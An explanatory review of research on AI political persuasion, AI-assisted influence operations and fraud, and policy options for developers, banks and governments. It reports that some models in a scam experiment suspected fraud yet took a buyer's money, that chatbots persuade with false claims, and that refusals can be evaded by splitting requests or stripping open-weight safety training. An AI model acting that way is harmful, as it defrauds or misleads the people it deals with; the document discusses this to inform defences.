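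AI can be more persuasive than skilled people in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters, who chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. AI changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When it had to write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

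False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up. This is a reason to doubt that audiences will reject AI propaganda, at least when it arrives as a rapid series of plausible claims.

People's choice of candidate is harder to change than their view of a policy. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues with more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Talking to a chatbot that favoured one candidate increased support for that candidate by 2–3 points on a 100-point scale. The scale measures a person's support for a candidate, not vote share, so someone who moves from 20 to 23 will probably still vote for the opponent.

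*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with videos, including real campaign advertisements, and found them about equally persuasive. The table shows how much of the effect lasted in each experiment with a follow-up.

| Experiment | What it measured | Effect at the time | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Support for immigrants' access to education and benefits, on a five-point scale | 0.36 points | 0.21 points after five weeks |
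| Lin and colleagues, described by Vargiu and Nai | Support for a candidate, out of 100 | 2–3 points | About a third remained after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 19 models | Agreement with a political opinion, out of 100 | About 10 points for GPT-4o | 36–42% remained after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI against experts | Agreement with a policy, out of 100 | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
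| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI against fundraisers | Donation to charity from a £1 bonus | 21 pence more | No detectable effect after about 4.5 months |

A campaign that wants votes should therefore hold these conversations shortly before people vote. Repeated conversations might have a longer-lasting effect, but these results come from one or a few conversations per person.

AI may also be better at getting supporters to act than at converting opponents. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions after a conversation of about seven minutes. AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, mostly among people who already supported the cause. The arguments that changed the most minds did not produce the most signatures. A campaign could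 therefore gain from AI without changing anyone's opinion, if supporters who would have stayed at home vote instead, though none of the experiments tested this.

Restricting the leading models would not fully remove AI's ability to shift opinions. In the study of 19 models, a small open-weight model shifted opinions by about 6 points. When a second model picked the most promising of at least 12 replies at each turn, the shift rose to about 9 points, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The second model was also a version of GPT-4o, so this setup still relied on a commercial company, though an open-weight model might be able to do the same job.

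### Getting people into the conversation

The median conversation with debaters and AI lasted 14 minutes, and propagandists can't pay thousands of people to chat for that long. After including the cost of getting people's attention, Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one person would cost $48–74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaigning. They still considered ordinary campaigning much easier to expand.

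Suppose a campaign texts a million people inviting them to chat, and 1% hold a full conversation. If the chatbot persuades 5% of those, and a third of them stay persuaded until election day, the campaign gains about 170 votes. Doubling either the chatbot's persuasiveness or the share of people who hold a full conversation would double the gain. American campaigns already send billions of texts per election cycle, so they could hold many such conversations, although many of the invitations would go to the same voters. A foreign government would probably have more trouble obtaining phone numbers and avoiding blocks.

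Networks of fake accounts could also make attention easier to get, because they can repost a story, reply to doubters and make one operator look like hundreds of independent people. This challenges the claim that AI reduces only the effort of writing. In *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI*, Murero (2026) reviewed the research and found good evidence that AI helps to produce content and partly automates coordination, but little evidence of campaigns that run themselves. Fake accounts can also limit an operation, as they did for TruHeight's contractor when many of its profiles stopped working.

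Murero warns that these networks are hard to detect and measure, so limited evidence doesn't mean they have little effect. This difficulty is a good reason to keep looking for them, but it doesn't make a large hidden effect likely.

Most of the influence operations that AI companies have described reached few people. OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) rated five of them on a scale of impact from 1 to 6, and none scored above 2. An operation with a score of 2 may post on several platforms, but its content hasn't spread widely beyond its own accounts. This evidence is biased because companies report only the operations they catch and have an interest in showing that they acted before much harm was done.

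### AI in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns and their allies used AI far more in the US midterm elections of November 2026 than in 2024. By one count, reported in Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026), they spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, over 3,000 times the 2024 figure. That implies they spent no more than about $62,000 in 2024. Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for about 90% of the advertisements.

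The $187 million paid for showing the advertisements. AI can make a video almost free to produce, but a campaign still has to pay to reach an audience, as one would expect if attention is the bottleneck.

Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had by 11 October found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% did not disclose that they used AI. Some campaigns used AI in place of stock footage, which is unlikely to mislead anyone about a candidate, but one video showed a Texas Senate candidate giving a fabricated monologue. A count of undisclosed AI videos does not distinguish between these uses.

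Labeling an argument as AI-generated may do little to make it less persuasive. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, chatbots that said they were AI were as persuasive as chatbots that claimed to be human. A label on a fabricated speech could matter more, because viewers would learn that the candidate never gave the speech.

Neither the spending nor the number of videos shows how many votes the advertisements changed. A campaign could find out by showing an AI-made advertisement in some randomly chosen areas and a conventional one in others, then comparing the results.

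Voters are also starting to approach chatbots themselves. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll in which 21% of US adults said they had used AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, or planned to. This removes the problem of getting people into a conversation mainly for the companies that run the chatbots, because an outside propagandist would have to influence what those chatbots say.

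### Taking advertising away from false-news sites

Many companies pay for misinformation without knowing it. Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *Companies Inadvertently Fund Online Misinformation Despite Consumer Backlash*, found that automated advertising systems place companies' advertisements on false-news sites. Companies that used these systems were about ten times as likely as other companies to appear on such sites. Most of the managers surveyed did not know that their own company's advertisements appeared there, and strongly preferred to avoid it. Some consumers turned away from companies that advertised on these sites, so managers also had a commercial reason to care.

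Many advertisers would therefore probably leave these sites if advertising platforms showed them where their money went and made the sites easy to exclude. But the study measured what companies and consumers wanted, not whether the sites closed or published fewer falsehoods after losing the income.

As with AI-made songs, low production costs help a site survive a partial loss of income. Suppose a site publishes 500 articles a month, earns $2,000 from advertising and pays $50 for hosting. If writers charge $10 per article, it loses $3,050 a month. If AI writes the articles for 1 cent each, it makes $1,945. The site would still make $145 if it lost 90% of its advertising income, and would lose money only if the cut exceeded 97%. Many operators might give up before then, because $145 a month is little reward for running a site, but partisans and governments might continue at a loss.

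### Removing accounts and punishing producers

Removing accounts should reduce the reach of misinformation most when a few people spread much of it. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts that had spread misinformation. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe et al., 2024) found that followers of those accounts also shared less misinformation afterwards. The study couldn't determine how much of this fall the removals caused, because the attack itself also changed what people posted.

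State operations can replace what they lose. The BBC exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, and within months several new sites were using the same methods and posing as newspapers from other American cities.

Sanctions haven't reliably stopped these operations either. In July 2023, the European Union sanctioned two Russian companies behind the Doppelganger campaign, which imitated the websites of real newspapers. In September 2024, the US Justice Department seized 32 web domains that the campaign was still using. Sanctions can make it harder for a contractor to move money or buy services in Europe, but a government can keep paying the contractor in its own country.

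Domestic campaigns are easier to punish. The fake Joe Biden robocall of January 2024 cost $1 and took 20 minutes to make, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The political consultant who commissioned it received a $6 million fine and faced 13 felony charges, although a jury acquitted him in 2025. PolitiFact notes that nobody repeated the trick during the 2024 election. The penalties may have deterred imitators, but few people may have wanted to copy it anyway. The penalties didn't discourage campaigns from using AI in advertisements two years later, though most of those advertisements carried much less legal risk.

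### Helping audiences

Warning people about AI in advance seems to work less well than correcting a specific falsehood. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 participants in total, that used a misleading AI-written article. Warning participants beforehand lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. Correcting the article afterwards did, and doing both removed the influence entirely.

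General warnings can also make people doubt things that are true. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at telling false news from true but too sceptical of true news. This seems to conflict with the finding that participants couldn't tell when a debater or chatbot was making things up, but it is easier to judge one news story than dozens of claims in a fast conversation.

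Corrections make people's factual beliefs more accurate, but have little effect on how they feel about a candidate or how they intend to vote. A campaign may therefore lose few votes when a fact-checker shows that one of its stories is false.

False claims in private conversations are even harder to correct. A fact-checker can write one article about a false story that a million people have seen, but each conversation with a chatbot is different. If checking a claim takes five minutes, checking the 37 claims in a typical AI conversation would take about three hours and help only one person. The company running the chatbot could check claims automatically as the model generates them, unless the propagandist is using an open-weight model.

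## What should AI developers do about fraud and abuse?

AI developers can probably do more against fraud by finding abusive accounts and passing scammers' payment details to banks than by training models to refuse individual scam messages. Refusals are more useful against sexual deepfakes, because refusing to undress people in photographs barely affects honest users and stops abusers who don't know another way to do it. The main writers on AI misuse agree that much of the defence has to come from outside the model, but they disagree about how much restrictions can add.

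### When is a restriction worth its cost?

Measures against a phishing email can act at any of the three stages in Anderljung and Hazell's Misuse Chain. A developer could limit access to the capability, a mail provider could reduce the harm by filtering the message, and the police could respond by arresting the sender.

*Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell's summary of their argument, advises developers and governments to act at the later stages of misuse where possible. Later measures usually disturb honest users less because whoever applies them has more information. A model receives only a request for an email, while a mail provider also sees who sent it, how many people it went to and where its links lead. Anderljung and Hazell still defend earlier restrictions where later measures fall short, the harm is severe or the restriction is well targeted. A 2025 journal version,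 written with Moritz von Knebel, keeps these conditions.

To weigh a restriction, they multiply two ratios:

Misuse-Use Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

Value Ratio = (misuses ÷ honest uses) × (harm per misuse ÷ value per honest use)

Targetedness Ratio = (% of misuses caught ÷ % of honest uses caught) × (effect on each misuse caught ÷ effect on each honest use caught)

A result above 1 means that the restriction prevents more harm than it costs. (The paper's verbal definition turns the Targetedness Ratio upside down, but the equation works as shown here.)

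Suppose honest people ask a chatbot for 100,000 payment emails, each worth $1 to them, and scammers ask for 100, each leading to $100 in losses. The Value Ratio is 0.1. A filter blocks 60% of the scam requests and 3% of the honest ones. Account monitoring takes time to notice a pattern, so it stops just 40% of the scam requests, but it stops only 0.05% of the honest ones.

| Safeguard and response | Harm prevented | Value lost | Tradeoff |
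|---|---|---|---|
| Filter; everyone it blocks gives up | $6,000 | $3,000 | 2 |
| Filter; nine in ten blocked scammers use another tool | $600 | $3,000 | 0.2 |
| Filter; blocked honest users also switch, losing 20 cents each | $600 | $600 | 1 |
| Account monitoring; nine in ten blocked scammers use another tool | $400 | $50 | 8 |

The filter's value depends on how many blocked scammers switch to another tool. If most do, the filter can do more harm than good, even though it catches scam requests 20 times as often as honest ones. The ratio also doesn't show the size of the benefit. Monitoring scores 8 but saves only $350 overall, while the filter saves $3,000 if everyone it blocks gives up. The formula leaves out what the safeguard costs the developer.

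Later measures against fraud have helped but have not solved the problem. Identity checks reduced scam advertisements by up to 29% in Meta's tests, and the UK's refund rule probably reduced the scams it covers. By Anderljung and Hazell's own conditions, restrictions therefore still have a role. Those who act later also don't always know more than the AI developer. A bank sees a customer pay a new account, but not the weeks of messages that led to the payment. OpenAI could see the Poipet network forging passports and recording its workers' debts.

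### Preparing for AI that anyone can use

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, propose reducing the harm an AI capability causes without changing the capability or how widely it spreads. They illustrate three kinds of adaptation with a spear-phishing attack on a company. Avoidance makes the attack harder to attempt, for example by hiding employees' contact details. Defence makes it less likely to succeed, for example by letting only a few employees open sensitive files. Remedy limits the damage afterwards, for example by keeping false documents among the real ones a thief might sell.

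Their main reason is that restrictions become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. The computing to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, but two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3, and supervising 29 organisations is much harder for a regulator than supervising one.

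Open-weight models can already write scam messages. They ran Squire's furniture scam for a few cents at most, so restricting only the newest models would not remove this ability. But adapting to these scams will deter scammers only if it makes scams less profitable, and refunds alone don't do that.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes between restricting the most advanced models and keeping a particular ability out of everyone's hands. Only a few companies can build the most advanced models at any time. But once a model has an ability, the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. Often, what first took a world-class computing cluster can be done on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years, so keeping the ability from everyone would mean monitoring more and more people.

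Toner calls the time before an ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", which society should use to build defences. Developers can lengthen it by delaying open releases and by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. Toner was writing about cyberattacks and biological weapons rather than fraud. The buffer has run out for scam text, but it could still matter for agents that can hold convincing video calls or keep up a fake romance for weeks without human help.

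The buffer may be short. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) estimates that the best Chinese models, which are open-weight, have historically lagged the leading models by about six months to a year, although recent ones compete with the leaders on some tasks. By comparison, the UK refund rule took effect ten months after its final version was published, and a voluntary code had already prepared many banks for it. A government that waits for a new scam tool to appear before drafting such a rule will probably be late. It doesn't have to wait, because payment holds and advertiser checks also work against human scammers.

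A weakness of this approach is that government is slow. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan prefer building defences across society to restricting AI, but acknowledge that this requires many agencies to legislate, spend money and cooperate. Restricting a few AI companies is simpler. The US government doesn't have a common definition of a scam, which suggests that this coordination will be difficult.

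### Can a model recognise a scam?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that a model usually lacks the context to distinguish criminal requests from legitimate ones. They write that "phishing emails are just regular emails". The harmful part is the web page or attachment, which the model isn't given. A model that refused to write anything a phisher could use would also have to refuse to write ordinary business email.

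Attackers can also divide the work. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by the same two authors, describes an attacker who has AI scan social media profiles, choose targets and write personalised messages as separate tasks. Each task looks harmless, and only the attacker's own software combines them. Mai and colleagues also got more help with criminal requests when they broke them into innocent-looking questions.

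Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences to operate where attacks arrive, through tools such as email scanners and lists of dangerous links. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would encounter 300 times as much spam if companies didn't invest in technology to stop it. Spam filters can work without identifying whether a person or a model wrote the message.

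The argument that models lack context is weaker for long conversations. Some models in Squire's experiment suspected a scam and took the buyer's money anyway. Developers may be able to train models to act on such suspicions, for instance by letting the buyer pay on delivery.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The evidence on fraud fits this view. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that training a model to refuse can hinder casual abusers. Such training does less against determined ones. Rescorla calls safeguards "modestly effective" on company-hosted models, but notes that people can remove refusal training from current open-weight models with little loss of ability.

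### Blocking abuse that needs no skill

Sexual deepfakes involve a different tradeoff. Narayanan and Kapoor first treated intimate images as an exception to their argument, then corrected themselves. A model can't detect whether the person in a photograph consented, so it can prevent this abuse only by refusing all intimate images. They still consider such a ban worthwhile, because society loses much less from banning AI nudes than from banning AI emails. Anderljung and Hazell go further and say tools such as DeepNude, an app that removed people's clothes in pictures, should not exist.

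The number of sexualised images fell after the restrictions on Grok's X account, which suggests that blocking works, although the restrictions did not cover Grok's own website. A developer that blocks this abuse should block it at the same time on its app, its website and the service it sells to other companies.

Developers of open-weight image models have to act before release, because they can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. The company behind Stable Diffusion removed sexual material from the training data for version 2.0. Users can add such material back by training the model further, but that takes more skill than typing a request.

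Whether to withhold an open-weight model altogether depends on its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor judged the marginal risk of open models to be substantial for non-consensual intimate images and low for finding security flaws. Their judgement about security may be out of date, given the British report of rising attacks that use cheap open-weight models. For scam text, one more open-weight model adds little risk, because scammers already have several that can write it.

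Developers of image generators could also make refund fraud harder without refusing any requests. They could put an invisible watermark in every picture, and shopping platforms could check photographs of damaged goods for it. Rescorla points out that tools for removing such watermarks already exist and that open models need not add one. But refund fraud pays so little per claim that spending half an hour removing a watermark could make it not worthwhile. A one-click removal tool would remove this deterrent. Platforms would also have to avoid penalising honest buyers who had used AI only to sharpen a photograph.

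### Limiting agents that run whole conversations

Automated conversation is a good target for restrictions because an agent that runs a whole scam conversation replaces a worker, while a chatbot that drafts one message saves the scammer only a few minutes. This holds at least as long as the scammer's alternative to an agent is hiring people.

Scammers have begun to automate this work. OpenAI banned a network that used both manual ChatGPT prompts and an automated chatbot to pose as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. According to Reuters, OpenAI thought the scheme likely defrauded hundreds of victims a month by pressing them to complete tasks that required large payments. The case doesn't show how many of those victims the scammers would have reached without automation.

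Limiting agents based only on their number of conversations would also hurt honest businesses. A shop's customers usually contact its support agent first, and their payments go to the shop. A scammer's agent is more likely to approach strangers, pretend to be human and send people's money to a changing list of accounts. Developers could review customers whose agents do several of these things, and train models to refuse instructions to deny being an AI. Refusing those instructions would have little effect on honest businesses, but it could ruin a romance scam that depends on the victim believing their partner is human.

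Gangs could move their agents to open-weight models, which limits what a developer can achieve alone. Narayanan and Kapoor propose requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. This requirement would cover the hosted open-weight models in Squire's experiment, but not models that gangs run on their own computers.

### Watching accounts instead of messages

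Monitoring accounts is easier than judging individual requests because an account provides much more evidence. Suppose a filter flags 60% of a scammer's requests and 3% of an honest user's. Blocking every flagged request would disrupt a lot of honest work. If the developer instead investigates accounts with at least six flagged requests out of 20, it catches 99.8% of scammers and wrongly investigates about one honest user in 50,000.

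Real monitoring will be less accurate, because this calculation treats every request as independent. A debt collector may send demands for payment all day and look suspicious every time, while a scammer can divide the work among several accounts. People should therefore review serious cases. Narayanan and Kapoor note that analysts have time to make finer judgements than an automatic filter, and can use an attack that has already happened as evidence of the account's purpose.

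Developers have to decide how much to reveal about this monitoring. Anderljung and Hazell warn that abusers can avoid detection more easily if they know how it works. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that companies reveal too little for anyone to judge how well monitoring works. A company could address both concerns by keeping the signs of abuse it looks for secret and publishing results, such as how many bans it reversed on appeal and how long abusive accounts operated before it caught them.

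### Sharing scammers' payment details

An AI agent that collects money for a scammer has to tell the victim where to send it. The company running the model may therefore have the scammer's account number before anyone has paid. Suppose 20 people each send $500 to a mule account before a victim complains and the bank freezes it. If the AI company had warned the bank after the first payment, it could have saved the other 19 victims up to $9,500 in total.

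Banks already have ways to use such warnings. According to Siadati and colleagues, banks combine their own monitoring with victim reports and feeds of suspicious account numbers, cryptocurrency wallets and internet addresses. Financial companies also exchange this information through industry groups such as FS-ISAC. AI companies could contribute to the same feeds and use them to search for linked accounts on their own services.

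OpenAI did some of this when it passed on what it had learned about the Poipet network. According to Fox News' *OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data*, it also signed an Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud in 2026, and one of its staff hopes the accord will lead companies to share more information. Signing an accord doesn't stop any payments, so the companies should report how many accounts banks froze because of their warnings and how much money was still in them.

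A warning can also harm an innocent person. An account number in a suspicious conversation may belong to a real shop that a scammer is impersonating, or to someone who doesn't know criminals are using the account. Banks should treat a warning as a reason to look at the account, and freeze the money only if the payments also look wrong. Companies can limit the loss of privacy by sharing only the payment details and the reason for suspicion.

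### Measuring what happens to the victim

As Squire suggests, developers should score models by how much the other person loses rather than by how often the models refuse. The same tests should include honest sellers. A seller who really has the furniture can still complete the sale with payment on delivery, but may lose the customer if the model refuses. Running an honest and a dishonest version of each conversation would measure both sides of the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and reveal models that protect buyers only by obstructing everyone.

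Outsiders may be better placed than developers to run these tests. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a company has little reason to build the most effective attack it can with its own model. If the attack works and no change to the model can stop it, the company has to admit that it is knowingly selling a tool for such attacks.

### Who pays for mistakes?

Every safeguard sometimes catches innocent people, and the consequences differ widely.

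| Mistake | Who suffers | How easily can they recover? |
|---|---|---|
| Refused AI request | Someone writing an ordinary email or checking a suspicious one | Usually within minutes, by rephrasing or using another tool |
| Failed identity check | Someone without accepted documents | Only if the company offers another way to sign up |
| Delayed payment | Someone paying a genuine bill | The money arrives, but perhaps after a deadline |
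| Closed bank account | A worker or business | Slowly, with wages and bills disrupted |
| Service refused by a payment company | A lawful business and its customers | By finding another provider or changing what it sells |

Refusals can hurt the people they are meant to protect. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports OpenAI's estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them. Someone checking a message may paste in the whole scam, so a filter that blocked any conversation containing scam text could turn away up to three potential victims for every scammer. The ratio is uncertain, since OpenAI can't count the scammers it fails to notice and benefits from a high figure. But people use ChatGPT to check for scams millions of times a month, which is a good reason not to block by wording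 alone.

Identity checks are expensive as well as intrusive. Meta's staff estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost $2 billion, not counting any lost revenue. An AI company could limit both problems by checking only customers who want to run agents on a large scale.

Measures outside the model have drawbacks too. If one in 10,000 bank transfers is a scam, and a bank holds 80% of the scams and 0.1% of the genuine payments, it will delay about a dozen genuine payments for each scam it holds. Most customers can wait a day, but someone buying a house may not be able to. The UK estimate of £44–56 million a year in extra costs covers firms' spending but leaves out their customers' lost time.

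Payment companies can also end up deciding which lawful businesses survive, as Civitai found when its card processor dropped it. This complicates the advice to act late in the Misuse Chain. A bank may make fewer mistakes than a chatbot, but each mistake can do much more damage. In Anderljung and Hazell's equation, that damage is the "effect on each honest use caught", and it can cancel out the benefit of the bank's better information.

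Restrictions on AI companies also raise a question of fairness. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan object that they burden toolmakers rather than the criminals who misuse the tools. Refund rules similarly burden banks, and both measures exist partly because the criminals are hard to reach. In their earlier essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers have a moral duty to bear some of the cost of misuse, because they profit from AI's honest uses, but that there is no legal mechanism to make them do so. Making developers pay for particular scams would be difficult without evidence that AI caused the loss.

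### Why catastrophic misuse is different

The case for putting most of the effort outside the model is weaker for rare disasters, such as a biological attack, because even a small chance of preventing one can justify a strict safeguard. Suppose one request in a billion helps cause an attack that does $100 billion of damage, while an ordinary request is worth $1. The Value Ratio is then 100, compared with 0.1 in the email example, and the same filter would be worthwhile even if nine in ten blocked attackers found another tool.

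That conclusion depends on a guess about the rate. If the true rate is one request in a trillion, the Value Ratio falls back to 0.1. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI disasters have no sound basis, because there is no set of similar past events or precise model to calculate them from. By contrast, researchers can count scams and fraud losses, though imperfectly.

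Halving the success rate of scams roughly halves the losses, and society can tolerate the remaining losses while it improves its defences. Partial measures are less reassuring when a single success would be catastrophic. If 20 groups each have a 10% chance of carrying out an attack, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. Halving each group's chance to 5% lowers that only to 64%.

Attackers may also want something other than money. Freezing a scammer's account takes away the reason for the scam, but a terrorist may spend money on an attack without expecting any back. The threat of prison won't deter someone who expects to die. Payment records can still help police find people buying dangerous materials, but this helps detect the attack rather than make it unprofitable.

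Society improves its defences against fraud by trying measures and seeing what works. UK banks, for example, had many thousands of cases a year to learn from as scams changed. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses and measuring how well they work, but warn that some damage could be permanent. Defenders can rehearse a response to a pandemic, but can't wait for several attacks to find out which defence works best.

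AI may also help people who want to build biological weapons more than it helps scammers. A scammer who loses access to a chatbot can hire a writer, but few people could so easily find another source of expert help in making a biological weapon. Rescorla notes that many ingredients for chemical and biological weapons are readily available, while the laboratory techniques are difficult and sometimes dangerous. Good advice on technique could therefore remove a bottleneck. Nuclear weapons are different because the material is much harder to obtain than the design. In one experiment, two physicists designed a plausible bomb from published sources.

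Safeguards in models are not sufficient. Anderljung and Hazell describe researchers who built a drug-discovery program with public data and software, then reversed a setting so that it looked for poisonous molecules. It listed more than 40,000 toxins within hours on a 2015 laptop. Someone would still have to make the poison, so Anderljung and Hazell also want companies that synthesise chemicals to screen orders, and the journal version of their paper adds screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Rescorla likewise expects defences against open-weight models to come mainly from controls on physical materials.

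Delay is also worth more against biological threats than against fraud. Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions can keep an ability from spreading for only a few months, and Toner doubts that adaptation would prevent a disaster if AI advanced very quickly. Withholding a scam tool for six months mostly postpones the losses, but six months' warning of a new biological danger could prevent deaths rather than just delay them if governments used the time to stockpile protective equipment, prepare vaccines and start screening DNA orders.
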